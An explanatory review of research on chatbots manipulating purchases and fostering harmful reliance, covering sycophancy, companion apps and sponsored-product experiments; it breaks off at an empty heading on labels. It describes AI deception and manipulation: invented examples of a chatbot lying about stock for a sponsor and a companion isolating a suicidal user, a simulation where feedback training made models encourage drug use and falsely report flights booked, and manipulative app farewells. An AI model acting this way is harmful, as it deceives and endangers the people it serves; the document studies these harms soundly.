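# Chatbot manipulation of purchases and self-harm: reliance, evidence and consumer protection law

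## What is manipulation by a chatbot, and what is overreliance?

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. People ask them what to buy, how to treat a rash and whether to quit a job, and some confide in them when in distress. A chatbot may manipulate a person, which means changing what they believe or do by bypassing their reasoning. A person may also overrely on a chatbot, which means relying on it more than is justified by how reliable it is or how well it serves their interests.

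The first of two invented conversations takes place on a bookseller's website. A woman asks the chatbot about three books she is considering as a birthday present for her father, who reads naval history. It replies that the first is dry, that most readers give up on the second and that newer research has overtaken the third. It then recommends a fourth book and says that only two copies remain. The warehouse holds hundreds, and the criticisms of the other three books have no basis. The publisher of the fourth book pays the bookseller for every copy sold.

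A large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text, produces the replies. The bookseller is the operator, the business that runs the chatbot for the public and sets its instructions, whether or not it built the model. These standing instructions are called the system prompt, and customers normally do not see them. Here the bookseller has written that every customer should end up with the sponsored title. Steering means directing a user towards an outcome that someone else has chosen, as the bookseller does here.

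The other conversation takes place on a companion app, a product that plays a friend, partner or fictional character. A man who has lost his job talks to it every night. One evening he writes that he has thought about hurting himself and wonders whether to tell his sister. The character replies that his sister would only panic, that nobody else understands him so well, and that he should stay and talk. In the system prompt, the company asked only for a character who is warm, loyal and good at keeping a conversation going, and no one there planned this reply.

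### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any communication meant to change what a person believes or does, whether by fair or unfair means. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adopts this division for its experiments.

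Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if that evidence holds up when the person examines it. If the bookseller's chatbot had pointed out that the first book runs to 900 pages and that her father might like something shorter, that would have been rational persuasion, even from a shop that openly wants the sale. Rational persuasion can also stir emotion. A frank description of what smoking does to the lungs can frighten someone and still give them a reason to stop.

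El-Sayed and colleagues define a chatbot's reply as manipulative if it meets three conditions. The reply is likely to shape, reinforce or change what the user believes, prefers or does. It works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. It is also likely to degrade the user's decision-making. "Only two copies remain" meets all three conditions, since people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

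The stock count is also false, so it is deception, which is manipulation that plants a false belief. But much manipulation needs no falsehood. For example, the companion character could have exploited the man's resentment using only true statements, by reminding him of a time his sister really did let him down.

Nudging changes how options appear without removing any of them or much altering their cost. Naming the sponsored book first would be a nudge. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as distinct from manipulation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reports no consensus on which nudges are manipulative. Some defenders of nudging argue that choices always have to come in some order, so choosing the order deliberately cannot be manipulative. The entry replies that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into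 one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors. The same reply applies to a shopping assistant that has to name some book first and picks the sponsored one.

Coercion takes away a person's options, by force or by a threat too serious to resist. El-Sayed and colleagues excluded it because they considered it largely hypothetical for a program that only produces text. If a chatbot threatens to end the conversation unless the user complies, they classify that as manipulation rather than coercion.

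Many definitions of manipulation also require secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. That fits the bookseller but is a poor general test, because manipulation can work even when people recognise it. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) gives the example of an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing. Buyers may know exactly what the smell is for, and it still works on them. He also objects on moral grounds that if exposure ends manipulation by definition, the job of preventing it falls to the victims, who must learn to spot it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation but not a requirement. This seems right, since a "sponsored" label beside the fourth book would not excuse the invented stock count.

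These categories mix in real conversations. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body, and a chatbot can do both in one reply.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Manipulation can hurt a person in two ways. Process harm is interference with the person's ability to weigh a choice and make it. Outcome harm occurs if the person ends up worse off as a result, in money, health or anything else they care about.

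Suppose the father loves the fourth book. His daughter has lost nothing she would notice, but the bookseller still gave her false reasons. Or suppose she sees through them and buys one of her original three. Akbulut and colleagues still count the failed attempt as a process harm. They count manipulation as an outcome harm only if it changes a person's belief or action and the change goes against that person's interests.

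Honest argument, which doesn't subvert anyone's reasoning, can also cause harm because nobody in the conversation knows everything that matters. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded, on good grounds, to give a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to. Similarly, a chatbot's recommendation to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

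Popular accounts tend to leave out these mixed cases. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a Google DeepMind announcement (King, 2026), contrasts a model whose facts lead to a good health decision with one that uses fear to push a person into a bad one. This is clear enough as an introduction, but the method and result are either both good or both bad, so it gives no guidance on the gift that happened to please. The distinction between method and result also matters in practice, because a developer can inspect a chatbot's replies for manipulative tactics before release, while outcomes depend on who reads them. Some legal definitions depend mainly on the outcome.

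### Overreliance and emotional dependence

Manipulation is something done to a person, whereas people often overrely on a chatbot without anyone pushing them to. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as relying on an LLM beyond its warranted capabilities, either by accepting wrong output or handing over a decision the person should have kept. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses much the same definition and gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms.

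Under this definition, overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. A person can trust a chatbot and still check its answers, or distrust it and follow its advice anyway because time is short. People can also rely on a chatbot too little, for example by ignoring its sound advice to see a doctor.

The definition of overreliance fits medicine and programming better than it fits the bookshop example. A gift recommendation has no correct answer for the woman to check, and she misjudges whose interests the assistant serves. Overreliance therefore needs to include mistaken trust in an assistant's loyalty as well as in its reliability. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that overreliance is harder to detect and may matter more where no benchmark for a right answer exists, as with life choices.

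They also separate single lapses from overdependence, a lasting pattern in which a person relies on the machine instead of their own judgement. Emotional dependence, the form that matters most for companion apps, means that the user needs the chatbot for comfort or company and is distressed without it. The man who talks to his companion every night may have become dependent in this way before the character mentioned his sister.

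*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) anticipated some of this. It devoted a category to harms that arise when users trust a model too much or treat it as human. In one example, an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the model replies that it is a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy. The paper also pointed out that people respond socially to human-like chatbots even when they know they are talking to a program.

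Few dialogue systems ran on language models at the time, and the document classed both overreliance and the exploitation of trust as anticipated risks. The main concern it raised about exploited trust was that users would give away private information, which is narrower than today's concern. It did include one recorded case, under the heading of false information. Medical practitioners testing a chatbot built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, asked whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and the chatbot replied, "I think you should."

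The list has since grown. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026) found that writers on human-like chatbots worried about emotional dependency and about people putting off getting help. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the concerns into twenty-one kinds.

### Where the influence comes from

The bookseller intends what its chatbot does. An advertiser who pays for placement might also intend what the chatbot does, or an outsider might, such as a fraudster who uses an LLM to pose as a customer's relative. In each case, a person uses the chatbot to get a particular result, and a contract or system prompt may record the plan.

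The companion app has no such plan behind it, but it does have an incentive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. If developers reward clicks or time spent, and guilt keeps people talking, then training can favour messages that make users feel guilty, even though no one asked for them. A system trained on long-run results has more opportunity to influence users in this way, because it can shift them gradually over many exchanges. Product design can add to this influence. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how remembered details and warm replies, none of them deceptive alone, can together affect a user's beliefs and attachments, so a reviewer who checked the companion's messages one at a time might find little to object to.

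A model may invent a medical fact or behave sycophantically without any plan or reward for engagement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest, and a sycophantic model can do damage simply by going along with a user's despair. El-Sayed and colleagues give two examples. In one, a romantic companion persuades a user that no one else cares as much, so as to maximise time in the app. In the other, a mental health chatbot keeps confirming a user's belief that nobody understands, and the user inadvertently learns not to seek professional help. The messages in the two cases could be nearly identical, so the user can tell little from the wording about which is happening.

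The sources overlap somewhat, because training on users' approval can produce sycophancy, but they call for different remedies. Banning paid placement, for example, would not stop a model from agreeing with everyone.

Failure to protect is also a separate problem. If the man had written about hurting himself and the chatbot had replied with a bland remark about the weather, it would have failed to protect him without steering him toward anything.

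### Does manipulation require intent?

Everyone would call the bookseller manipulative. The companion app is the hard case, and the answer depends on whether manipulation has to be deliberate.

Many philosophers say that manipulation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes definitions by Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo that include the word "intentional" or "intentionally". The best argument for their view is that words alone do not show whether a remark is manipulative. Klenk, who disagrees with them, gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder depending on why the speaker said it. Carroll and colleagues add that some notion of intent is needed to separate a systematic pattern from a fluke. Under their definition, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects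 some objective. This does not imply that the system is conscious, and it leaves the designers responsible.

Klenk argues against requiring intent with the example of a web shop whose owner uses software to test several page designs and automatically keep the one that sells most. The winning design contains a trick that pressures customers. The owner never meant to trick anyone and may not know the trick is there, yet customers face the same pressure as if he had designed it himself. Klenk proposes indifference as the mark of manipulation: an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the choice of method is not explained by an aim to show people their reasons. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) also holds that a program's behaviour can be manipulative without intent.

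Klenk admits that the indifference test has a problem too. An LLM has no built-in concern for showing people their reasons, so the test might count everything it writes as manipulative. As a compromise, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intention to a system based on its designers, its product or its user, or asking what effects were foreseeable, as in negligence law.

Both camps exclude pure accidents, since Klenk still requires that the influence aim at something. They disagree about whether aiming at sales or long conversations, with no care for the means, is enough to count as manipulation. Intent plainly matters for blaming a person, but the indifference test seems more useful for protecting users, because it covers the companion app and does not require proof of intent. Even researchers who share a framework define manipulation differently. The 2024 definition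 by El-Sayed and colleagues concerns what replies are "likely" to do, while Akbulut and colleagues write in 2026 of "deliberately" circumventing a person's reasoning. The word "deliberately" suits experiments in which the researchers give the model a covert goal.

### Why purchases and self-harm belong together

People may ask a chatbot for help with choosing a birthday present or with a suicidal crisis. In both conversations, a person describes a need to a program that answers fluently and seems to be on their side, then acts on the reply with little means of checking it. One kind of harm can also lead to another. In one example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a mental health chatbot persuades an anxious user to avoid public places, and the user then gives up a job and falls into financial hardship.

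The two cases still differ greatly. A seller gains directly from a purchase, so it has an obvious motive to steer the shopper. No business gains from a customer's self-harm, but a companion app may well gain from the hours of conversation that precede it, so training and design are more likely causes than deliberate steering. Self-harm is also harder to remedy, because injury and death cannot be undone, while a shopper can often return a purchase.

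The evidence on purchases and self-harm differs for the same reason. Akbulut and colleagues state that researchers cannot justify inducing real harm in people for an experiment. Researchers can give volunteers a small sum and test whether a chatbot changes how they spend it, but they cannot have a chatbot isolate someone in distress to see what happens. Knowledge about self-harm therefore has to come from simulated users, surveys, chat records and court cases.

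## Why do people come to rely on chatbots, and does reliance make them easier to steer?

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and Fang (2026) argue that emotional reliance on chatbots often starts by accident in conversations about something else, much as colleagues become friends by working together. For example, someone might ask for help with a job application, mention that they were made redundant, get a kind reply, and remember it the next time they have a bad evening. Shi and Fang cite a study run in collaboration with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which people talked to an AI about personal matters for five minutes a day. After 28 days, their preference for seeking support from AI had risen by 11.6%, and their preference for seeking it from other people had fallen by 10.3%.

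### How reliance builds up

Reliance begins with the chatbot's answer, which arrives complete and often sounds just as sure when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how closely people check such answers. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 participants reasoning puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, along with an AI assistant that was sometimes faulty. People did far better with an accurate assistant than with a faulty one. Using the assistant also made them more confident, even after it had led them into an error. Shaw and Nave call this tendency to adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

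The obvious explanation is that chatbots save people effort. In Swissinfo's *How AI chatbots can make you buy almost anything*, Felix Schakols, a marketing researcher at the University of St Gallen, gives the example of insurance, where a chatbot spares people the time and expertise needed to compare clauses and deductibles. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. Shaw and Nave tested the explanation more directly by paying participants for each correct answer and telling them how they had done. If people followed faulty answers only to save effort, money and feedback should have stopped them. Both changed how well people did overall, but a faulty assistant still lowered their accuracy.

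People differ in how readily they accept a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants looked up information with a chatbot and could use fact-checking tools. Some never questioned its replies, while others checked every one because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for it.

A chatbot's human-like manner gives people a social reason to rely on it, in addition to the practical one. The best evidence is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an openly available model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to eager for friendship. The "steering vector" in the title refers to this adjustment, not to steering users. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes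 every weekday for four weeks.

The warmer versions raised people's sense of being understood by about 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with the colder ones, and their sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points. Reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information, rose by only 2.7 points. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the warmth caused the difference, although participants reported their own reliance. The topic of conversation had a larger effect, with people assigned to emotional topics scoring 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics.

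People became most attached to a moderately friendly model, and the most effusive version put them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more friendship-seeking, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model scored not far below the level that produced the most attachment.

Shorter experiments give mixed results. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people judged a flood-risk budget with an assistant's help, and neither a warm tone nor personal context detectably changed how much they relied on the assistant. The plain, neutral version was the most persuasive. But participants in *The Decision to Verify* agreed more with a warm chatbot's wrong answers than with a neutral one's. Warmth may matter most when people are unsure of the answer, and it may take weeks to have an effect. Neither explanation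 has been tested directly.

Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. Those participants clearly noticed the memory, and it made the model seem slightly more like a friend, but it left most outcomes unchanged. Memory may add little because a friendly tone already makes a model feel personalised, since people rated the warmer versions as more personalised even when these had no memory. A month is also a short time to build a shared past.

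Constant availability is the least tested factor, and none of these experiments varied it on its own. Kirk and colleagues found that sadness at parting rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. This fits the idea that people come to count on a chatbot being available, but it doesn't show that constant availability created the need.

### Agreement with the user

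The evidence for sycophancy is stronger. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case the community had judged that the poster behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

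In one of three experiments that followed, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was willing to disagree. The sycophantic chatbot's users rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues reported that its replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain why users were less willing to make amends.

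In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not weaken the effect either. For companion apps, *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a loop, drawn from earlier research, in which affirming replies encourage users to disclose more, and disclosure deepens the relationship and the reliance. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intention to return after a single conversation, but did not track whether they came back.

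### How training for approval can produce exploitation

Users' approval can shape how a chatbot replies. Developers commonly collect judgements about which replies people prefer, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the chatbot towards replies that score well. A reply can score well merely because it pleased someone, even if it did not help them, so this training can make the chatbot sycophantic. If people are won over by different things, the chatbot can score even higher by treating them differently.

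Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this happening in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small model with ordinary safety training and trained it further on thumbs up or down ratings from other LLMs playing users. Some of these users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs. Others tried to book a flight through an assistant, not knowing that its booking tool had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and the booking assistant was reporting flights as booked when they weren't.

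In the next experiment, only 2% of the therapy users were "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful replies. Their background notes implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A further check showed that this happened even when the notes did not mention gullibility, so the model could use other cues.

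Neither remedy solved the problem. Mixing in safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but the booking assistant then stopped lying and started talking people out of their trips instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, as would be expected if the tests report averages and a model misbehaves with only one user in fifty.

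No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the susceptible users themselves. The experiment therefore shows that training can lead a chatbot to find such users if they exist and reward harmful behavior, but it doesn't show how many there are.

In the later trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Ratings from single conversations, which developers often train on, therefore overstate how much people will like a friendly model in the long run. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than the average.

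Sharma, who worked at Anthropic, and colleagues then tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite harmful replies. When they picked the replies it scored highest, from as many as 32 candidates, the rate of harmful replies changed little. So the incentive that Williams and colleagues built into their simulation does exist in real ratings, but this preference model did not fully reproduce it or correct for it. None of these studies documented a chatbot in public use singling out its most susceptible users.

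### Tactics at the moment of goodbye

Companion app makers have a more direct reason to keep users, because many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had an LLM write the user's side of short conversations, sent a farewell after four exchanges, and collected 200 replies from each app.

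Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in an average of 37.4% of cases, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used it. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the character would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described grabbing the user by the arm.

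Manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and then receive either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative ones. After the plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of that effect and enjoyment explained none of it, while anger helped to explain why people answered the pushier messages. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave.

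Market pressure may not stop this. In another experiment, clingy and coercive farewells made people say they would abandon the app, but the "one more thing" message did not, even though it was the most effective at keeping them in the conversation.

It is harder to establish whether anyone planned these replies. De Freitas and colleagues see them as part of the apps' default behaviour because they appeared after only four exchanges, and the absence of such replies from Flourish suggests that a company can avoid them. But outside auditors cannot tell whether a reply results from an instruction in the system prompt or from training. Some of these apps also let users create characters, so a clingy personality might come from a user rather than the company.

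General-purpose chatbots show milder forms of the same behaviour. DarkBench, a set of prompts from 2025, tests chatbots for "dark patterns", which are designs that mislead people into choices they did not intend. On average, 48% of its prompts drew such behaviour from the 14 models tested. Its successor, *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues), has 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. Across nearly 40 models, the average rate was 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. The two tests use different prompts and categories, so the lower rates do not show that chatbots have improved.

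Success rates also varied widely around the average. Prompts about user retention, which test whether a model cultivates a bond to keep people coming back, succeeded more than 70% of the time in both languages. Prompts that invited a model to present itself as human-like succeeded less than 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour and had three LLMs do most of the grading, so the figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced many of them.

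### Heavy use and loneliness

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known trial of how weeks of chatbot use affect people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and in topic (personal matters, impersonal matters or anything the person liked).

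People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The trial does not show that the extra time caused this. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, and their averages ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28. Someone whose month went badly for other reasons may have talked to the chatbot more as a result. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for what happened to them afterwards.

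They also had no group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the season or the holidays could account for this. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, reports that participants received $100 for completing the study. Because they were paid to use a chatbot every day, the study provides little evidence about who would have kept using one unasked.

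The randomized comparisons complicate the usual account. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either chatbot voice were less dependent than people who typed, though this advantage faded with heavy use. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than free conversation, but Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance. The two trials used different comparison groups and different measures. One measured distress and need, while the other included acting on advice. Their disagreement is a good reason not to treat reliance as a single quantity.

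*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), an earlier survey of companion-app users, also leaves cause and effect unclear. It reports that heavier users had smaller social networks, but acknowledges that people may see less of others as they chat more, or may turn to a chatbot because they already lacked company. It found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness.

Random assignment gives clearer but more modest results. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of their participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to miss the AI more while liking it less. About one extra person fell into this group for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. Four weeks with the warmer versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

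### Handing over judgement

An Anthropic study of real conversations shows what heavy reliance on chatbots looks like. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without people reading the transcripts. They looked for conversations in which users could form false beliefs, let the chatbot's moral judgement replace their own, or hand over decisions that should reflect their own values.

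Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Conversations on personal topics carried more risk: around 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

In some of these conversations, users asked for the exact words to send to a partner, when to send them and what to say next, then came back for more instructions. Some of the most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first. A few sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Roughly a quarter of the heavily reliant users seemed to have no working support from other people, but most had some, and a few had plenty.

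Little of this looks like steering users toward a sponsored book. The users usually asked for verdicts and scripts, and the model supplied them. Where beliefs became distorted, the model had most often agreed sycophantically and had much less often made things up. The risk also rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users rated, but the researchers could not separate changes in the models from changes in who gave feedback and how much they confided.

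### Are reliant users easier to steer?

People who rely heavily on a chatbot are plausibly easier to steer, because they check its recommendations less and so are less likely to catch a biased one. If they are also attached to it, refusing its suggestions may feel like letting down a friend. This link is an inference, because none of the studies described here tested it. To do so, researchers would have to measure or create reliance first, then expose people to a chatbot that pushes them towards someone else's goal, and see whether the more reliant ones give way more often.

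De Freitas and colleagues came nearest to an experimental test of whether reliance makes people easier to steer. They had 1,160 people chat with a companion for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and then gave some of them the "one more thing" message. It worked just as well after the short chat as after the long one. This counts against the idea that manipulation needs a relationship to build on, but it is weak evidence about reliance, because ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot are very different from months of nightly conversation. De Freitas and colleagues also point out that a tactic based on curiosity may need less of a bond than one based on guilt.

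Other findings give the claim some support but do not establish it. Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI deferred to it more. But they did not assign trust at random, and people who scored lower on reasoning ability or enjoyed thinking less showed the same tendency, so trust may not be the cause. Following a faulty puzzle answer is also a mistake rather than a case of being steered, because the answer serves nobody's interest. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. This might mean that trust makes people easier to influence, but it might equally mean that people who like what they hear call it objective.

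In the Anthropic data, signs of dependency and distorted judgement rise together, and so do cases where users acted on a false belief or regretted a message. This is the largest body of evidence, but perhaps also the easiest to misread, because Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations and could not tell which came first. The categories also overlap. A user who brings every decision to Claude counts both as reliant and as someone whose decisions Claude may be taking over, so some of the correlation follows from the definitions.

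In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to exploit overdependent users, but the researchers had decided in advance that those users would reward harmful replies. The simulation therefore shows what a model learns if dependent people are easy to influence, without testing whether they are. Self-reports are also inconclusive. Some users of a chatbot that carried advertising said they had outsourced their decisions to it, but they may have been describing a feeling that came after the choice.

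Personality could also explain both why people rely on chatbots and why they are easy to steer. In *Personalized to Persuade*, agreeableness and knowledge of AI predicted how much people relied on the assistant, but the assistant's style did not. An agreeable person might rely on a chatbot and also give in to salespeople, without the first causing the second. Experience with chatbots could even make people harder to steer. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* who had a better understanding of chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, and some heavy users may have learned where chatbots tend to fail.

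Kirk and colleagues have already done half of the missing experiment. They showed that researchers can use random assignment to increase people's reliance on a chatbot over a month, with participants' consent and while monitoring their welfare. If the chatbot recommended a sponsored product in the final week, with a few pounds at stake, the same design could test whether the people it had made more reliant were more likely to buy it.

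## How far can a chatbot change what people buy?

A chatbot told to promote certain books can get most people to choose one of them, at least when the books are cheap and someone else pays. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this on 2,012 Americans who read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average, and picked one to receive after the study. The software secretly gave sponsored status to one in five of the books they saw.

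The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the others and as well suited to the reader's request. If people still favoured them, the cause had to be the way the shop presented them. The researchers preregistered both of their experiments, meaning they committed to their predictions and analysis in advance.

### Five ways to sell a book

Two versions of the shop promoted sponsored books through placement alone. One was an ordinary search page that showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top. The other was a chatbot that showed a row of five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. This chatbot gave each book its original catalogue description and did not push any of them.

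In the remaining versions, the researchers instructed the chatbot to talk people into choosing the sponsored books. With plain persuasion, the shop disclosed nothing. With labelled persuasion, people read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and the word "Sponsored" appeared beside those books. With concealed persuasion, the researchers also told the chatbot to be subtle enough that nobody would notice.

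Everyone who got a chatbot was randomly assigned one of five leading models from early 2026. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people.

The table scales the results to 1,000 shoppers in each version. If people had chosen at random, 200 of them would have picked a sponsored book. The detection score in the fourth column runs from 0 to 100% and measures how well people could identify which books the shop had promoted.

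| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book, per 1,000 | Above the 200 expected by chance | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, placement only | 224 | 24 | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Chatbot, placement only | 268 | 68 | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Chatbot, plain persuasion | 612 | 412 | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot, labelled persuasion | 555 | 355 | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 407 | 207 | 9.5% | 38.2% |

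If the 1,000 shoppers had chosen at random, 800 would have picked an unsponsored book. Plain persuasion led about half of those 800 to choose a sponsored one instead.

Placement had much less effect. The search page's 24 extra choices could easily be due to chance. The placement-only chatbot beat chance, but its lead over the search page was too small to be statistically significant. Replacing a search box with a conversation therefore changed little by itself, and most of the effect came from what the chatbot said about the books.

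Salvi and colleagues emphasise that chatbot persuasion nearly tripled sponsored choices compared with search, from 22.4% to 61.2%. That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it needs to, because the search placement barely worked as advertising. The experiment also didn't test a search page with the chatbot's glowing descriptions of sponsored books and grudging descriptions of the rest. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the effect required a conversation and how much came from one-sided text.

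An earlier experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), used a much simpler choice. Participants talked to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, then chose between two products in a hypothetical purchase. The assistant asked about their preferences and subtly steered them towards one product without lying. About 36% of participants would have switched products if the assistant had steered them the other way.

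This 36% is the difference between pushing people in one direction and pushing them in the other, whereas Salvi and colleagues compared a push with no push. If both pushes in the 2024 experiment were equally strong, each changed the choice of about 18% of people. That is close to the 21-point gain over chance from concealed persuasion in 2026, and well below the 41-point gain from plain persuasion. The comparison is rough, since choosing between two products is very different from choosing from a catalogue of thousands.

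### Who noticed the sales pitch

After choosing a book, people said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the shop had favoured. Their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who said no scored zero.

Only 22.3% of people reported any bias when the chatbot used plain persuasion, but those who did named the right books 80% of the time. The low overall score of 17.9% therefore comes mostly from people who never became suspicious.

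When the persuasion was concealed, 14.6% of people reported bias, not significantly more than the 11.7% who reported it on the search page. People's guesses there about which books the shop had favoured were only slightly better than chance. Some people apparently suspect any shop of bias, so some of the 14.6% may not have spotted anything.

Concealment also made the chatbot less persuasive. For every 1,000 shoppers, it cut the number who noticed bias from 223 to 146, but about 205 fewer chose the sponsor's products. A seller interested only in immediate sales would have had little reason to ask for concealment, because most shoppers didn't notice the bias even when the chatbot wasn't hiding it.

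In the 2024 experiment by Werner and colleagues, most participants noticed the steering, while 39% did not. The higher detection rate in 2024 does not show that steering by newer models is harder to notice, because the survey questions differed and offering only two products may have made the assistant's preference easier to see. The steering also worked on participants who noticed it, though less strongly.

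### Labels and warnings

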